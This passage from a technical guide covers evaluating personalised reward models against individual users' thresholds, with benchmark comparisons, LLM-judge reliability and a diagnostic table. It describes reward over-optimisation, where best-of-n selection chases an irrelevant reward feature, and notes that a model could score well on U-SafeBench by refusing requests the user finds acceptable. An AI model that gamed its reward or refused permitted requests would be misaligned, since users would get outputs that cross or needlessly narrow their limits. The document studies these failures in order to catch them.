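Selecting the best of several candidates can also go wrong. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), one version of a personal reward model chose worse texts as it got more candidates to choose from. It ended up scoring 12.5%, below the 13.6% for random choice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers an explanation. If a reward combines real acceptability with an irrelevant feature, strong optimisation may mostly increase the irrelevant feature. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses, even though the reward predicted acceptability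 well in the training data. The problem isn't specific to personal models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce language models of different quality.

Developers should therefore finish by having the system answer new requests for each person and asking that person to judge the results. They should count the responses that cross the person's threshold and also ask whether the acceptable ones are too tame. If the system picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, they can repeat the test with 1, 4 and 16 candidates. A rejection rate that rises with the number of candidates suggests that the system is choosing responses that the reward model overrates. These tests also need large samples, since a person who rejects none of 60 responses could still have a true rejection rate of nearly 5%.

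### A comparison of eight methods

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested eight ways of modelling preferences and reported results for individual users as well as averages. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated personas | 6 | 100% | 51–59% |
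| TL;DR | Human annotators | 5 | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Existing reward models | 8 | 87% | 33–93% |

The methods' performance differed by up to 36% where users strongly disagreed, but nearly all the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR, where users mostly agreed. A design that learns a user embedding together with a general preference had the best average results, beating separate models for each user by up to 6%.

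Dong and colleagues define a minority user as someone who agrees with the majority vote less than half the time. User 8 in Personal-LLM agreed with it 33% of the time. The pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate model captured them. The design with the best average captured them only partly, so a developer who looked only at averages would have chosen the wrong method for user 8.

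Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at safety and reasoning. The researchers took a model that already did well on both and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with the two synthetic datasets but stayed largely stable with TL;DR. Developers who add personal thresholds should therefore repeat their general safety tests, especially for limits that apply to everyone.

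There is little evidence about minorities. Only five of the 19 users were human, and all five agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. User 8 is a reward model with perfectly consistent preferences. One method learned a new user's preferences from 30 to 300 comparisons, but this test also used simulated users. Most people in PRISM gave fewer than 30 comparisons.

The definition of a minority user would also miss most people with a strict threshold. Each of the ten people in the opening example agrees with the majority on 92 of 100 pairs, so none of them would count as a minority user, even though the model gets the other 8 pairs wrong.

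### What current benchmarks measure

Three recent benchmarks test whether AI systems respond to differences between users:

| Benchmark | Material | Source of the correct answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench, April 2026 | 2,830 questions, one per user, with two responses each | Written criteria for each user | Best reward model 75.9% |
| UXBench Pro, October 2026 | 1,000 cases, plus 800 pairs for testing reward models | Users' own choices, for the 800 pairs | Best reward model 76.9%, or 81.9% with user profiles |
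| U-SafeBench, 2025 | 1,936 instructions paired with user profiles | Annotators and GPT-4o | Average safety score 18.6%, best 63.8% |

None of them shows a person the same response at several severities, so none can be used to locate a person's threshold. They also don't label which pairs lie on opposite sides of one. But each has features that a boundary test could use.

#### Personalized RewardBench

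Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one response that followed a user's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. The second, rejected response usually leaves out something the user wanted, whereas a response beyond a threshold contains too much of something. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a model has learned a stable preference.

The headline accuracy of 75.9% came from a model that received no information about the user. It could score above chance because some personal criteria overlap with what most people like, and because the responses also differed in general quality. For questions about society and culture, people rated the preferred responses 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Adding users' raw histories lowered accuracy, but first converting the histories into likely criteria restored it and often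 improved it. When given the true criteria, Gemini was right 98% to 99% of the time.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's ranking of six reward models matched the results of using them to select responses or train language models. The rank correlations were 0.26 for selecting the best of 16 responses and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation must be about 0.89 to be significant at the usual level. The least accurate of the six reward models led to the second-best responses in both tests.

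#### UXBench Pro

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) draws its cases from users of a Chinese AI assistant. Each user's profile records seven facts, such as age group, region, education and how often the person gives feedback. Two people with the same profile get the same predictions, so the profile can't represent an individual's threshold. The researchers also removed violent, sexual, drug-related and self-harm content, which is sensible for a public dataset but excludes most of the subjects on which people have sharp limits.

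On the 800 pairs, the profile raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% that human annotators achieved when predicting users' choices. Accuracy improved most on pairs that differed in style, from 62% to 76%.

The most useful part of the experiment for a boundary test is the control with scrambled profiles. An evaluator with no information about the user preferred the unpersonalised response 62.5% of the time, which fell to 54.8% when it saw the user's real profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this drop, so a little over half of the drop depended on the profile matching the user, and the rest came from having any profile.

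Hong and colleagues also show how an average can mislead. Evaluators favoured personalised responses in 62.8% of comparisons for users who often gave feedback of both kinds, but in only 39.5% for users who gave none. The pooled figure was 45.2%, and weighting the groups equally raised it to 49.9%.

#### U-SafeBench

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tests whether language models refuse requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for a particular user. For example, a question about how long a person can survive without food may be idle curiosity, but the answer could harm someone with anorexia. The benchmark has 157 user profiles, 1,507 instructions that are harmful for the user they are paired with, and 429 that are harmless for a user with a different profile. Pairing the same instruction with different users is a good way to separate the effect of the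 user from the effect of the content.

The 18 models tested, which are now old, refused an average of 18.6% of the harmful instructions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. It refused 83.5% when the researchers first had it list what to avoid for that user.

These scores measure agreement with somebody else's idea of what the user should receive. The researchers treat buying margarita ingredients as a risk for a person with depression, who may disagree. A diagnosis doesn't establish where the user's own threshold lies, so a model could do well on U-SafeBench by refusing things that the user finds acceptable.

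#### The closest existing data

*RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 reward models on varied preferences, and the best ranks 70% of pairs correctly. The responses differ in style rather than severity, though. PluriHarms comes closer to a boundary test because the same 100 people rated all 150 requests, most of them borderline. But Li and colleagues kept at most two of the 11 versions of any request, so no complete severity ladder remains. People also rated how harmful each request was, not what they would accept in a response.

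### When a language model can replace human raters

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a language model to judge responses instead. This works best when the rule is explicit. The judge in Personalized RewardBench, given each user's written criteria, chose the same response as human raters in 97.5% of pairs. In U-SafeBench, a small language model classified whether responses were refusals, and its labels matched human labels in 92 of 100 cases.

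Even the 97.5% figure needs careful interpretation, because the two responses in each pair were very different. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the rejected responses an average of 0.12 for meeting the user's criteria, while the judge gave them 0.39. A judge can rank two very different responses correctly and still draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in a different place than people do. This is more likely because language models have their own thresholds when they rate responses.

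Language model judges do much worse when they have to guess what a person wants. In UXBench Pro, general language models without user profiles predicted users' choices only 55% to 65% of the time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared language models with people on data from real conversations. People considered the personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although language model judges widely rated them as better. The models also marked 20% to 40% more facts about a user as relevant to a request than people did. The models agreed strongly with one another, so a majority vote among several of them would not have revealed the error.

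A language model can therefore help to write ladders, check that the versions contain the same facts, detect refusals and apply a rule that the person has stated precisely. Developers shouldn't use it to decide where an individual's threshold lies unless they have compared its labels with that person's, including labels close to the threshold. A reasonable standard is that the model disagrees with the person no more often than the person disagrees with themselves on repeated items. Few people will give enough labels to establish this, so developers may have to validate the model on a smaller group and keep checking it on others.

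### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy is high, but some people's boundary accuracy is low | Pooled labels, or too few boundary pairs in training | Retrain with boundary pairs from these people and test on new ladders |
| Boundary pairs are right, but the model undervalues vivid, acceptable responses | A general preference for mildness, or a gradual slope | Score pairs in which both responses are acceptable |
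| The drop is sharp but at the wrong severity | The majority's threshold, or a different view of what is severe | Ask the person to rate severity separately from acceptability |
| The drop is in the right place but too wide | A smooth reward function, or an average of several thresholds | Compare neighbouring steps for people with known thresholds |
| Scores vary widely between paraphrases | Sensitivity to length or style | Add paraphrases at each level and try to predict the level from style alone |
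| Another person's model works equally well | An unused personal part, or people with the same threshold | Swap models between people whose thresholds clearly differ |
| One person has a very low score | Bad luck, or a boundary the model has missed | Test the same person on new pairs |
| Demographic groups score equally, but individuals complain | Strict people spread across all groups | Report results by person and by threshold |
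| The reward model passes, but the system's responses cross people's limits | Too much optimisation, or a reward that fails on partial text | Vary the number of candidates and have people judge the output |
| A language model judge approves, but people object | The judge's own threshold | Compare the judge with people's labels near their thresholds |
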